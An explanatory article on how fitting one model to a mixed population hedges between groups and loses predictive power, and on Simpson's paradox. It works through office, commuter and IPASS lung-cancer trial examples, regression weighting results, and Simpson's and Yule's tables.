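# Fitting one model to a mixed population: lost predictive power and Simpson's paradox

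## What does it mean to fit one model to a mixed population?

The members of a mixed, or heterogeneous, population differ in how an outcome depends on its predictors, in their average levels, or in both. For example, patients respond differently to the same drug, and pupils begin a course at different levels and gain from it at different rates. Researchers often fit one model, with one set of parameters, to everyone's data without using group membership. This pooled model draws on all the data, so it often predicts better for a small group than a model fitted to that group alone. But the model that fits best overall can predict poorly for most members of the population, and a trend in the pooled data can be the opposite of the trend within every group, which is called Simpson's paradox. Both problems arise in psychology, medicine and machine learning.

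A firm wants to use how far its staff live from work to predict how many minutes they take to get there. Half cycle, at 4 minutes per kilometre. The other half drive, at 1 minute per kilometre plus 5 minutes to park. The cyclists live 5 km away on average and take 20 minutes, while the drivers live 10 km away on average and take 15. Distance is the predictor and travel time is the outcome. Cyclists and drivers are subgroups, meaning parts of the population that share some attribute, even if the firm never recorded who drives.

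### Models and best fit

A model here is a rule that turns predictors into a prediction using adjustable numbers called parameters. In the straight-line model minutes = a + b × kilometres, the parameters are a and b. Fitting the model means choosing their values from data. The most common method, least squares, chooses the values that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the observed and predicted times.

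The simplest model has one parameter, a single guess used for everybody. If three people take 10, 20 and 60 minutes to do a task, a guess of 20 leaves errors of 10, 0 and 40, whose squares sum to 1,700. A guess of 30, the mean, gives the lowest possible sum, 1,400, even though none of the three people takes 30 minutes. Kennaway (1998), in *Population statistics cannot be used for reliable individual prediction*, proves that the least-squares estimate of a quantity is always its mean.

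Another common criterion is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. If the errors are normally distributed with the same spread everywhere, both criteria give the same line.

"Best" therefore refers to a total over the cases in the data, so the best fit changes with the cases. In an example from the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), the outcome is the square of the predictor, plus noise. If the predictor ranges evenly from −1 to 1, the best line is flat. Its slope is +1 if the range is 0 to 1, and −1 if the range is −1 to 0, although the underlying curve is the same each time. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) points out that two studies with the same variables and the same model can therefore find different slopes without contradicting each other, if the true relation is curved and their cases cluster in different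 ranges.

### How groups can differ

Groups may differ only in their average level. If some drivers park at the door and others park ten minutes' walk away, each extra kilometre adds a minute to both groups' journey times, but the second group's times are ten minutes longer at every distance. Plotted against distance, the two groups' times form parallel lines.

The relation between distance and travel time differs between cyclists and drivers. The within-group slope, the change in the outcome per unit of the predictor among members of the same group, is 4 minutes per kilometre for cyclists and 1 for drivers. Statisticians call such a difference effect heterogeneity, and use the same term when a treatment works better in one group than in another. The between-group slope compares only the groups' averages. On average, drivers travel 5 km farther than cyclists and take 5 minutes less, so this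 slope is −1 minute per kilometre. It need not equal the within-group slopes, and a line fitted to the pooled data combines all three.

The best single guess also depends on each group's share of the data. With equal numbers of cyclists and drivers, the best guess for the whole staff is 17.5 minutes. If nine in ten cycle, it becomes 19.5. A pooled model fitted at one firm can therefore fail at another where cyclists and drivers have the same journey times but the proportion of cyclists is different. A pooled model is hedging when it settles on a compromise like this because doing so minimises its average error.

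### Scoring predictions

An error of 6 minutes means little until one knows how much travel times vary. The usual remedy is to compare the model with the crudest forecast available, which is to guess the average for everyone. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample $R^2$*, write this as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{MST}}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error of the model and MST that of guessing the average. If guessing the average gives 50 and the model gives 40, R² is 0.2, and the model has removed a fifth of the squared error.

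When a least-squares line is scored on the data it was fitted to, R² lies between 0 and 1. On new cases R² has no lower limit, and a negative value means that guessing the average would have worked better. Predictive power is the reduction in error on new cases, so R² must be computed on new cases to measure it. Researchers without new data usually estimate it by cross-validation. They divide the data into equal parts, fit the model on all parts but one, predict the part left out, and repeat until they have predicted every part.

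The two versions differ because fitted parameters partly reflect chance features of the sample. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, gives formulas for the size of the loss under least squares. It depends on the number of cases, the number of predictors, the true strength of the relation and how evenly the cases are spread. With 100 evenly spread cases and 10 predictors, the formulas imply that the predictors must truly account for about 12% of the variance before the model should predict better than the average. With 50 cases the threshold is about 24%, which is a reason to hesitate before splitting a dataset into groups. Tipton also applies the formulas to a published attempt to predict the personality of 624 people from 1,821 measures of their smartphone use. They show, from the design alone, that ordinary least squares could not be expected to predict better than the average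 there, but that ridge regression, which shrinks the slopes towards zero, could.

Yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient has a disease, call for a different score. The most common is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of positive cases caught against the share of negative cases wrongly flagged as the threshold for raising an alarm moves. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, showed that this area is the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one. In their example, a reader rated 109 brain scans, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-point scale of suspicion, which gives 2,958 possible pairs of one normal and one abnormal scan. Counting 1 for each pair in the right order and a half for each tie gives about 2,642 points out of 2,958, or an AUC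 of 0.893, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged while misinforming every patient. Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, therefore needs a separate check. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) repeats a description of calibration as the "Achilles heel of predictive analytics". In a mixed population, a model may rank the members of each group well and still predict risks that are too high for one group and too low for the other.

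### Statistical significance and predictive power

A statistically significant result is evidence that an effect is not zero, and with a large enough sample, even a tiny nonzero effect will usually be significant. For example, the correlation r measures how closely points follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a sample of 10,000 people, a correlation of 0.05 is about five standard errors from zero, well past the usual threshold for significance. Yet the line accounts for only r², or 0.25%, of the variance.

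A predictor can be statistically significant year after year and still add almost nothing to predictions on new data. In *Evaluating a candidate predictor beyond statistical significance*, Okuma, Ishige and Kikuchi (2026) tested whether air pressure was associated with daily attendance at a Japanese psychiatric day-care unit over four years. The association was significant in every year, with attendance 0.3 to 0.7% higher for each extra hectopascal. They then compared predictions for days that the model had not seen. A baseline that used only the weekday and the attendance two weeks earlier explained 55 to 69% of the variance. Adding air pressure changed R² by between −0.018 and +0.030, and by +0.005 on average. Attendance at this unit followed a fixed timetable, which left little for the weather to explain, so the result doesn't show that weather is a poor predictor in general.

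The same gap appears on a larger scale in genetics. Genome-wide association studies search the whole genome for variants that accompany a disease, and *Why significant variables aren't automatically good predictors* (2015) reports that the significant variants found by then had been disappointing for making predictions about patients. Conversely, *Resolving Interpretation Challenges in Machine Learning Feature Selection With an Iterative Approach* describes regressions on biomedical pain data that predicted moderately well even though their coefficients were often not significant.

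How much, then, does a given correlation help with a single case? One answer uses the prediction interval, the range that should contain a new person's outcome with, say, 95% probability. Its width is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors. A predictor with correlation r leaves a share 1 − r² of the variance, hence √(1 − r²) of the standard deviation, and so narrows the interval by

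$$1 - \sqrt{1 - r^2}.$$

A correlation of 0.5 narrows the prediction interval by 13%. *On Correlation and Prediction Interval Reduction* (Piaget-Rossel and Rousson, 2024) illustrates this with the heights of 1,078 English fathers and sons, collected in the late nineteenth century, which have a correlation of 0.50. Someone who knows nothing about a son can predict his height to within 14.0 cm either way. Knowing the father's height reduces that to 12.15 cm. Halving the interval would take a correlation of 0.87.

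Kennaway set the easier task of predicting only whether a person is above or below average on one variable from whether they are above or below average on another. If the two variables follow a joint normal distribution, the points form an elliptical cloud. Squeezing the ellipse into a circle tilts the axes, and the share of the circle where both variables are on the same side of average is the share of correct guesses, (1/π) arccos(−r). At r = 0.5, two thirds of guesses are correct, compared with one half for blind guessing. Being right 95% of the time requires a correlation of 0.988, and 99% requires 0.9995. In *What the Correlation Coefficient Really Tells Us About the Individual* (2013), Gardner and Neufeld integrated the same distribution and got matching figures, with 67% correct at r = 0.5 and 86% at r = 0.9.

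Guesses are more reliable for people who score far from the average. The table's last column gives Kennaway's figures for the share of people whose scores are extreme enough for the guess to be at least 95% reliable. The narrowing of the interval follows Piaget-Rossel and Rousson.

| Correlation r | Variance explained | Narrowing of prediction interval | Correct guesses, above or below average | People with a 95% reliable guess |
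|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 2% | 56% | almost none |
| 0.5 | 25% | 13% | 67% | 0.4% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 40% | 80% | 21.7% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 56% | 86% | 42.6% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 86% | 95.5% | 81.5% |

Ninety-five percent is a strict standard, which Kennaway borrowed from the conventions for detecting trends, and many decisions don't require it. A casino can profit from small edges because no single bet matters much to its results. *What Correlations Mean for Individual People* (Mõttus, 2022) gives the example of job applicants, whose conscientiousness and later performance correlate at about 0.25. Of those in the top third for conscientiousness, 43.6% end up in the top third for performance, compared with 33.3% by chance. An employer who hires hundreds of people may find that improvement useful, although most of the conscientious applicants still don't reach the top third for performance.

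All of these figures could arise without hidden groups. With a correlation of 0.5, predictions for individuals are poor even when one line holds for everybody, because unmeasured causes scatter people around it. The same correlation could come from fitting a single line to groups that follow quite different ones, in which case a better model would recover some of the lost accuracy. We can't tell these cases apart from the correlation alone.

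In the commuter example, the groups are known. A model that uses only distance must predict the same travel time for a cyclist and a driver who live equally far away, and least squares will tend to place that prediction between their real times. This raises the question of how the best available rule for the whole staff can be a bad one for nearly everybody in it, and how much accuracy is lost. A second question is how a trend that holds in every group can reverse when the groups are combined. Travel time increases with distance for both cyclists and drivers, but the drivers live farther out and take less time to get to work, so a chart of the whole staff can show travel time falling as distance grows.

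## How does one model hedge between groups and lose predictive power?

Suppose that an office plays background music, and its manager wants to predict how much people get done from how loud the music is. Some people (group A) work better the louder it gets, and others (group B) work worse. Both groups hear the same range of volumes. Volume, x, has mean 0 and variance 1 in each group, and output, y, follows

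$$y = x + e \ \text{ in group A}, \qquad y = -x + e \ \text{ in group B},$$

where e is noise with variance 0.25, which stands for everything else that affects a person's output.

A line fitted to either group alone predicts output well. Within each group, output has a variance of 1.25, with 1 from volume and 0.25 from noise, so the line has an R² of 1/1.25, or 0.8.

### Equal groups

Now the manager fits one line to equal numbers from both groups, without recording who belongs to which. At a volume one unit above average, output averages +1 in group A and −1 in group B. The guess with the lowest squared error is the mean of the two, which is 0. The mean is also 0 at every other volume, so the pooled line is flat and its R² is 0. It predicts average output for everybody, although volume accounts for four fifths of the variance in each group.

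These predictions also fit few people closely. If the noise is normally distributed, 68% of the people who hear that louder volume fall within 0.5 of their own group's line, but only 16% fall within 0.5 of the pooled prediction.

*Mixture Modeling*, a set of course notes by Mueller, simulates a similar case with 2,000 film ratings. Half come from people who love romantic comedies and half from people who hate them, and the predictor is how romantic the film is. The slopes within the groups are about +3 and −3. A single line fitted to all the ratings has a slope of 0.09, which is not significant (p = 0.21), and an R² of 0.0008.

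The ratings still contain evidence of the two groups. A program that searched for two lines at once, without knowing which group each viewer belonged to, found slopes of 2.97 and −3.10. A simpler version of the search, written by hand, settled on two nearly flat lines. But knowing both lines does little to improve predictions for a new viewer of unknown type, because the guess with the lowest squared error still lies midway between them.

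### Unequal groups

Suppose next that 70% of the staff belong to A. If the pooled line has slope b, a member of A is off by (1 − b)x plus noise, and a member of B by (1 + b)x plus noise. The mean squared errors are therefore

$$\text{MSE}_A = (1-b)^2 + 0.25, \qquad \text{MSE}_B = (1+b)^2 + 0.25.$$

Least squares minimizes the average of the two groups' mean squared errors, weighted 70 to 30. The best slope is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the overall R² is about 0.13.

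The mean squared error is 0.61 for group A and 2.21 for group B. Guessing the average for everyone would give 1.25. The model therefore predicts group B much worse than the average does, and its R² within that group is −0.77. It predicts group A better than the average does, but its error there is more than twice the 0.25 that a line fitted to A alone would leave.

The line with slope 0.4 has the lowest total squared error because A is larger. Moving the slope from 0 to 0.4 reduces the squared error by 0.64 for each member of A and raises it by 0.96 for each member of B. With 70 people in A and 30 in B, A's total falls by 44.8 and B's rises by 28.8. Moving the slope from 0.4 to 0.5 would lower A's total by 7.7 but raise B's by 8.7, because squared error rises faster as B's errors grow.

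The table gives the same calculation for other mixtures.

| Share in group A | Pooled slope | Overall R² | Mean squared error, A | Mean squared error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.89 | 1.69 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 2.21 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 2.81 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 3.49 |

As the minority shrinks, the overall R² improves but the predictions for the minority get worse. With 10% of the staff in B, the overall R² of 0.51 looks respectable, but the error for B is nearly three times the error from guessing the average.

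How far the fitted slope shifts from A's toward B's depends on the measure of error. If there were no noise and the manager minimized the average absolute error instead of the squared error, the best slope for the 70/30 staff would be 1, which fits A perfectly and makes no adjustment for B.

### Losing statistical significance

Hedging also weakens the evidence that volume matters. Suppose the manager has data on 50 people, 35 from A and 15 from B, and volume is normally distributed. A slope's t-value is the estimate divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of its chance error. By convention, a slope is significant if its t-value is above about 2 or below about −2. Fitting each group separately would typically give t-values of about 12 for A and −8 for B, while the pooled slope of 0.4 would typically have a t-value of only about 1.7.

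Most software would report about 2.7 by default, because the ordinary standard error is too small here. Its formula assumes that the points scatter equally widely around the line at every volume, which isn't true in the mixed office. The groups' lines cross at the average volume, so only noise separates people from the pooled prediction there. Away from the average, the lines diverge, and the variance around the pooled line grows as 0.25 + 0.84x², from 0.25 at the average volume to 3.61 two units away.

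The extreme volumes also have the most influence on the slope, much as a push at the end of a seesaw tilts it more than a push near the middle. The chance error of the slope therefore depends on the average of x² times the squared residual u², where a residual is the gap between an observed and a predicted outcome. The ordinary formula multiplies the two averages instead:

$$\text{ordinary: } \sqrt{\frac{E[x^2]\,E[u^2]}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{1.09}{50}} \approx 0.15, \qquad \text{robust: } \sqrt{\frac{E[x^2u^2]}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2.77}{50}} \approx 0.24.$$

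(Both formulas are this simple only because x has mean 0 and variance 1.) The second is the robust or "sandwich" standard error, associated with the econometrician Halbert White. Its usual name, "heteroskedasticity-consistent", refers only to unequal scatter, but *Models as Approximations I* points out that in large samples the formula is also correct when the true relation is curved. This is useful in a mixed population because, if the share of group B changes with volume, the average output of the whole staff follows a curve even though each group follows a straight line. However, 50 people may not be a large enough sample for the formula to be correct.

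More data would restore the significance of the 70/30 slope but not its predictive power. With 10,000 people, the robust t-value would be about 24, but R² would still be 0.13 and predictions for group B would still be more accurate without the model. In the half-and-half office, the true pooled slope is 0, so no amount of data would reveal an effect of volume.

### How much hedging costs in general

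The loss in the example follows from a general rule called the law of total variance. Let $m_g(x)$ be the average outcome in group g among people whose predictor has the value x. If the model knows only x, its best prediction is the average of these group means, weighted by each group's share of the people at that x. The variance of outcomes around this prediction has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(y \mid x) = \underbrace{E[\text{Var}(y \mid x, g) \mid x]}_{\text{noise within groups}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}(m_g(x) \mid x)}_{\text{loss from hedging}}.$$

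Knowing the group removes the second part and leaves the first. Under squared error, the loss from hedging is therefore the variance of the group predictions at a given x, averaged over all values of x. For two groups with shares π and 1 − π, the loss at x is

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\bigl(m_A(x) - m_B(x)\bigr)^2.$$

In the office, the two predictions are x and −x, which differ by 2x, so the average loss is 4π(1 − π). This loss is 1 in the half-and-half case and 0.84 in the 70/30 case. Adding the noise variance of 0.25 gives the totals of 1.25 and 1.09.

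The loss grows with the square of the gap between the groups' slopes, so small differences do little harm. If the slopes were 1 and 0.9 instead of 1 and −1, the loss with equal-sized groups would be only 0.0025. A pooled model may more than make up for that by estimating its slope from twice as much data.

The loss also disappears wherever x determines the group. Among the commuters of the previous section, a cyclist living 8 km away takes 32 minutes and a driver takes 13. If half the staff at that distance cycle, the best guess is 22.5 minutes, which is wrong by 9.5 minutes for everyone. If everyone at that distance drives, the best guess is 13 minutes, which is right for everyone. A straight line can't always follow such changes in the mixture, so its loss may be larger than the formula gives.

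Where the groups do overlap, a model that uses only x cannot recover the lost predictive power, however it is fitted. A shared model can avoid the loss if it receives the group as an input or can infer it from other inputs.

### The cost for probabilities

Log loss is a common score for models that predict probabilities. If a forecast gave probability q to the outcome that occurred, its loss is −log₂ q bits. A forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit either way, while a confident forecast has a small loss when it is right and a large one when it is wrong. Fitting by maximum likelihood is the same as minimizing the total log loss.

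Suppose an outcome has a probability of 0.9 in one group and 0.1 in another of equal size. A model that forecasts each group's probability has an average log loss of 0.47 bits per case. If the model can't distinguish the groups, its best forecast is 0.5 for everyone. This hedge raises the loss by 0.53 bits, to 1 bit per case. The average squared error also rises, from 0.09 to 0.25, and the increase of 0.16 is the variance of the two groups' probabilities.

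The pooled forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, since half of the people who receive it have the outcome. But a person at 90% risk gets the same forecast as one at 10%.

The general formula for the loss is

$$H(y \mid x) - H(y \mid x, g) = I(y; g \mid x),$$

where H is entropy, the average log loss of the best possible forecast. The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much group membership reveals about the outcome once x is known.

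The average again obscures which group loses more. If 70% of people belong to the high-risk group, the pooled forecast is 0.66 and the average loss from hedging is 0.46 bits. Each member of the majority loses 0.23 bits, while each member of the minority loses 0.99 bits. The minority would lose less with a forecast of 0.5.

A model can lose more than this if it also gets the shape of the outcomes wrong. In the half-and-half office, outcomes at high volume form two separate clusters. A model that describes them with one wide normal distribution, equally wide at every volume, loses 1.16 bits per person compared with a model that is given each person's group. Membership in one of two equal groups carries at most 1 bit, so at least 0.16 bits of the loss comes from the wrong shape. A forecast with two peaks could avoid that part of the loss without using anyone's group.

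### Why headcount alone does not set the compromise

In the office the pooled slope was the headcount average of the two groups' slopes, because volume varied equally in both. Suppose now that the members of B sit near the speakers, where volume swings more, so that its variance is 4 for them and still 1 for A. With 70% of the staff in A, the pooled slope is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 1 \times (+1) + 0.3 \times 4 \times (-1)}{0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 4} \approx -0.26.$$

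The minority now determines the sign. The mean squared error for A is 1.85, so this time the majority would have a lower error with no model.

If the groups have the same averages, or the model gives each group its own intercept, least squares fits a weighted average of the groups' slopes, with each weight proportional to the group's size times the variance of the predictor within it. Otherwise the slope across the group averages also affects the fitted slope, so the pooled trend can run opposite to the trend in every group.

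Many studies in economics and medicine have a yes-or-no predictor, such as whether a person received a treatment. If a share P of a group received it, the predictor's variance in that group is P(1 − P), which is largest when P is one half. Angrist (1998), in *Estimating the Labor Market Impact of Voluntary Military Service*, worked out how this variance affects an estimated effect. In a simplified version of his example, two groups of applicants are the same size, and 90% of the first group and 50% of the second enlist. A regression that controls for group but assumes one common effect weights these groups in proportion to their variances, 0.09 and 0.25. The first group therefore gets a weight of 26%, although it supplies 64% of the veterans.

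Angrist then compared the two kinds of weighting using earnings data for men who had applied to the US military between 1979 and 1982. Matching compares veterans with similar applicants who did not enlist and weights the results by the number of veterans. With this method, the estimated gain in nonwhite veterans' 1991 earnings was \$1,026. The regression estimate was \$1,278, about a quarter more. For years up to 1984, the two methods gave almost identical results, so the weights don't always matter much.

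Elwert and Winship explain in *Effect Heterogeneity and Bias in Main-Effects-Only Regression Models* why least squares uses these weights. If the effect is the same in every group, it can be estimated more precisely in groups where the treatment varies more, so giving those groups more weight produces the most precise overall estimate. If the effect differs between groups, that precision is a poor reason to give some people more weight than others.

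When a treatment is rare in every group, P(1 − P) is close to P, so the regression weights each group roughly in proportion to its number of treated members. It then estimates approximately the effect on the treated, even though they are a small minority. Słoczyński (2018), in *Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous*, showed that the coefficient is a weighted average of the effects on treated and untreated people, and that the smaller of these two groups gets the larger weight.

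*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) applies this result to the pay of remote jobs in 35,618 LinkedIn postings. About 13% of the postings were remote, but the regression put 81% of its weight on the effect for those postings. After correction for labelling errors, remote work was associated with about 13% higher pay for the jobs that were remote, and would be associated with about 23% higher pay for the rest. The regression's single estimate was about 15%, which is a poor guide to what most of the jobs would pay if they were remote.

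A pooled slope equals the plain average of individual slopes if those slopes are unrelated to how much each individual's predictor varies. *Estimation of Average Effects in Short T Heterogeneous Panels* (2023) states this condition for repeated measurements on the same people or firms, where each has its own starting level. When the condition fails, researchers can get the right average by fitting a separate line to each person or firm and averaging the slopes. That average may still predict badly, as the slope of 0.4 did in the office.

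Hidden groups can cause more error when a model has several predictors. Elwert and Winship simulated 100,000 people in two equal hidden groups, with one variable affecting a second and both affecting a third, as schooling might affect skill and both might affect pay. When only one of the three effects differed between the groups, a single regression of the third variable on the other two recovered the correct average effects. It failed when the effect of schooling on skill differed along with either of the effects on pay. In some of these cases, the regression would find a direct effect of schooling on pay where none existed in either group. Elwert and Winship attribute the failure to group membership, which is a confounder because it influences both skill and pay.

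### A lung cancer trial

The IPASS trial shows the same problem in medicine, with effects in opposite directions. In *Gefitinib or Carboplatin–Paclitaxel in Pulmonary Adenocarcinoma*, Mok, Wu and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned 1,217 patients in East Asia with advanced lung cancer to standard chemotherapy or gefitinib, a pill that blocks the protein EGFR. EGFR drives the growth of some tumours, often because its gene has mutated. All the patients had adenocarcinoma, a type of tumour, and nearly all had never smoked or had smoked only lightly in the past.

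The main measure was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grew or the patient died. The hazard ratio compares the rate of these events on gefitinib with the rate on chemotherapy, so a ratio below 1 favours gefitinib. The last two columns give the share of patients whose tumours shrank substantially.

| Patients | Number | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) | Response, gefitinib | Response, chemotherapy |
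|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,217 | 0.74 (0.65 to 0.85) | 43.0% | 32.2% |
| With EGFR mutation | 261 | 0.48 (0.36 to 0.64) | 71.2% | 47.3% |
| Without EGFR mutation | 176 | 2.85 (2.05 to 3.98) | 1.1% | 23.5% |

A doctor who knew only the pooled result would give gefitinib to everyone. That would nearly triple the rate of progression or death among patients without the mutation, only one of whom responded to the drug in the trial.

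The pooled hazard ratio was also a poor summary of the whole group. The review *Epidermal growth factor receptor (EGFR) mutation and personalized therapy* notes that the usual method of estimating a hazard ratio assumes that it stays constant over time, but in the full trial gefitinib did worse than chemotherapy at three months, equally well at six and better at twelve. Median progression-free survival was 5.7 months on gefitinib and 5.8 on chemotherapy, but after a year 24.9% of patients on gefitinib were free of progression, compared with 6.7% on chemotherapy.

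Mok and colleagues suggest that the mixture of patients explains this reversal. Among patients without the mutation, 21 of 91 on gefitinib were still being followed without progression at four months, compared with 58 of 85 on chemotherapy. These early failures made gefitinib look worse at first. By eight months, 18 patients without the mutation and 108 with it remained, so later comparisons mostly reflected the patients gefitinib helped. The survival curves crossed in the full trial but in neither subgroup.

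The usual clinical information would not have revealed the split, because gefitinib did better in every clinical subgroup the researchers examined, including those based on sex, smoking history and stage of disease. They had to test the tumours to find the split, and they recommended testing before the first treatment whenever possible.

The subgroup evidence is limited because the researchers planned the comparison as exploratory and could determine mutation status for only 437 patients (36%). Still, the tested patients were similar to the rest in age, sex and other characteristics, and the difference between the two hazard ratios was very unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.001). Among the 780 patients of unknown status, the hazard ratio was 0.68, close to the pooled figure, as expected if this group also mixed patients with and without the mutation.

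The opposite effects are on progression, and the evidence for opposite effects on length of life is much weaker. According to *Review of EGFR TKIs in Metastatic NSCLC, Including Ongoing Trials*, patients with the mutation went a median of 9.5 months without progression on gefitinib and 6.3 on chemotherapy, but lived about equally long (21.6 and 21.9 months). The review's likely explanation is that many patients switched to the other treatment after their cancer progressed. For patients without the mutation, early data from Mok and colleagues suggested a higher death rate on gefitinib but were too uncertain to rule out no difference.

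Like the slope in the office, the pooled result depended on who was in the trial. About 60% of the tested patients had the mutation, because the researchers had selected people likely to have it. In two other gefitinib trials that didn't select patients this way, the shares were 12% and 15%. The drug could therefore look much worse in an ordinary group of lung cancer patients, even if its effect in each subgroup were the same.

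## What is Simpson's paradox, and when does pooling reverse a trend?

In Simpson's paradox, an association that holds in every group vanishes or reverses when the groups are combined. The lung cancer trial doesn't fit this definition, because its pooled result was the opposite of the result in only one of the two groups of patients.

The paradox is named after the statistician Edward Simpson, who published an example in 1951. In his example, 40 of 52 patients received a treatment and the other 12 did not. The table, based on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021), shows how many recovered.

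| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 8 of 13 (62%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Women | 12 of 27 (44%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 (50%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

The treatment looks useful for men and useful for women, but useless for patients in general.

### Averages with different weights

The overall recovery rate in each arm is an average of the men's rate and the women's rate, weighted by the share of each sex in that arm:

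$$\text{treated: } \frac{13}{40}\times\frac{8}{13} + \frac{27}{40}\times\frac{12}{27} = 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50$$

$$\text{untreated: } \frac{7}{12}\times\frac{4}{7} + \frac{5}{12}\times\frac{2}{5} \approx 0.33 + 0.17 = 0.50$$

Men made up 33% of the treated patients and 58% of the untreated. They recovered more often than women with or without the treatment, so their larger share of the untreated group raised that group's overall recovery rate. If both groups had matched the whole sample's ratio of 20 men to 32 women, the recovery rates would have been 51% with the treatment and 47% without it.

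The same reasoning works for any number of groups. Let $r_T(g)$ and $r_U(g)$ be the recovery rates of treated and untreated people in group g, and let $w_T(g)$ and $w_U(g)$ be the group's share of each arm. The difference between the overall rates is then

$$R_T - R_U = \underbrace{\sum_g w_T(g)\,[r_T(g) - r_U(g)]}_{\text{effect within groups}} + \underbrace{\sum_g [w_T(g) - w_U(g)]\,r_U(g)}_{\text{difference in mix}}.$$

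In Simpson's table, the effect within groups is +4.4 percentage points. The share of men is 25.8 points lower in the treated arm, and untreated men recovered 17.1 points more often than untreated women, so the difference in mix contributes −0.258 × 0.171, or −4.4 points, which exactly cancels the effect within groups.

The association reverses if the difference in mix is larger than the effect within groups. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives an example that the demographer Nathan Keyfitz found in Canadian data from 1971 to 1976. French-speaking families had more children on average than English-speaking families, both in Quebec (1.80 versus 1.64) and in the other provinces (2.14 versus 1.97). Yet in Canada as a whole they had fewer (1.85 versus 1.95). Families were smaller in Quebec whichever language they spoke, and 85.3% of the French-speaking families lived there, compared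 with 6.1% of the English-speaking ones.

### History

Karl Pearson and colleagues described a similar effect in 1899, as did Udny Yule in 1903. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) points out that Pearson, Yule and Simpson all wrote about associations that disappear rather than reverse. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel included a reversal as an exercise in their 1934 logic textbook. Colin Blyth introduced the name "Simpson's paradox" in 1972.

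The arithmetic of Simpson's paradox is consistent, so it isn't a paradox in the strict sense. Pearl calls the arithmetic "Simpson's reversal" and the surprise it causes "Simpson's paradox."

### Three varieties

Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, describes a hospital with 100 male and 100 female patients. The disease kills 30% of the males and 60% of the females. Doctors try a new treatment on 80 of the males and 40 of the females, then publish the results without separating the sexes.

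Suppose the treatment does nothing. Of the 120 treated patients, 24 males and 24 females die, which is 40%. Of the 80 untreated patients, 6 males and 36 females die, which is 52.5%. The treatment appears to save lives because the doctors gave it mostly to males, who were less likely to die anyway.

The table adds two cases in which the treatment changes the death rate by the same amount in both sexes.

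| True effect in each sex | Deaths, treated | Deaths, untreated | Pooled difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 52.5% | −12.5 points |
| 5 points more deaths | 45% | 52.5% | −7.5 points |
| 10 points fewer deaths | 30% | 52.5% | −22.5 points |

Each row illustrates one variety of the paradox:

- In Yule's association paradox, the groups show no association, but one appears on pooling.
- In association reversal, the pooled association has the opposite sign to the one in every group. Here a treatment that kills some patients seems to save them.
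- In the amalgamation paradox, the pooled association lies outside the range of the group associations. Here a useful treatment looks more than twice as good as it is.

These categories overlap. The usual definition of association reversal also covers cases where the association is zero in the groups or in the pooled data, so it includes both Simpson's table and Yule's hospital. Apart from ties, every reversal is also an amalgamation paradox, because the pooled figure falls outside the range of the group figures.

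### When can a reversal happen?

The difference in mix is zero if each group makes up the same share of both arms, or if untreated people have the same recovery rate in every group. A reversal therefore requires the grouping attribute to be related to both the treatment and the outcome. A harmful treatment can look helpful only if the people who receive it tend to belong to groups that recover more often even without it, like the males in Yule's hospital.

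Pooling can reverse a trend even when the treatment has the same effect in every group, as it does for males and females in every row of the table above. Different effects across groups cannot cause a reversal on their own if each group makes up the same share of both arms.

The grouping attribute is often a confounder. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who sleep in their clothes are more likely to wake up with a headache. Drinking heavily the night before makes both more likely, and the association disappears among people who drank the same amount.

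Even when the attribute is related to both variables, the difference in mix may be too small to reverse the association. In Yule's hospital, this difference lowers the treated death rate by 12.5 points relative to the untreated rate, so it can hide any harm smaller than that but no larger one.

Whatever the group sizes, pooling cannot reverse the trend if every treated group recovers more often than every untreated group, because an average always lies between the lowest and highest values that go into it. In Simpson's table, untreated men (57%) recovered more often than treated women (44%), so the treated and untreated ranges overlap. Whenever they do, some choice of group sizes will produce a reversal.

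### Why randomisation helps

A randomised trial assigns treatment by chance, so in a large trial both arms will have nearly the same share of men, smokers, older patients and any other group, including groups that nobody has recorded. The difference in mix is then close to zero, and the pooled effect is close to the average of the group effects.

Random assignment offers less protection in small trials. If a researcher chose 12 of Simpson's 52 patients at random to go untreated, there would be about a one in ten chance that seven or more of them were men, which is at least as large an imbalance as the one in his table.

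Pooling several randomised trials can also bring the problem back. Suppose one trial enrols mildly ill patients and treats half of them, while another enrols severely ill patients and treats three quarters of them. In the combined data, the treated patients are sicker on average than the untreated ones, even though each trial was randomised. Researchers avoid this by estimating the effect within each trial and then averaging the estimates.

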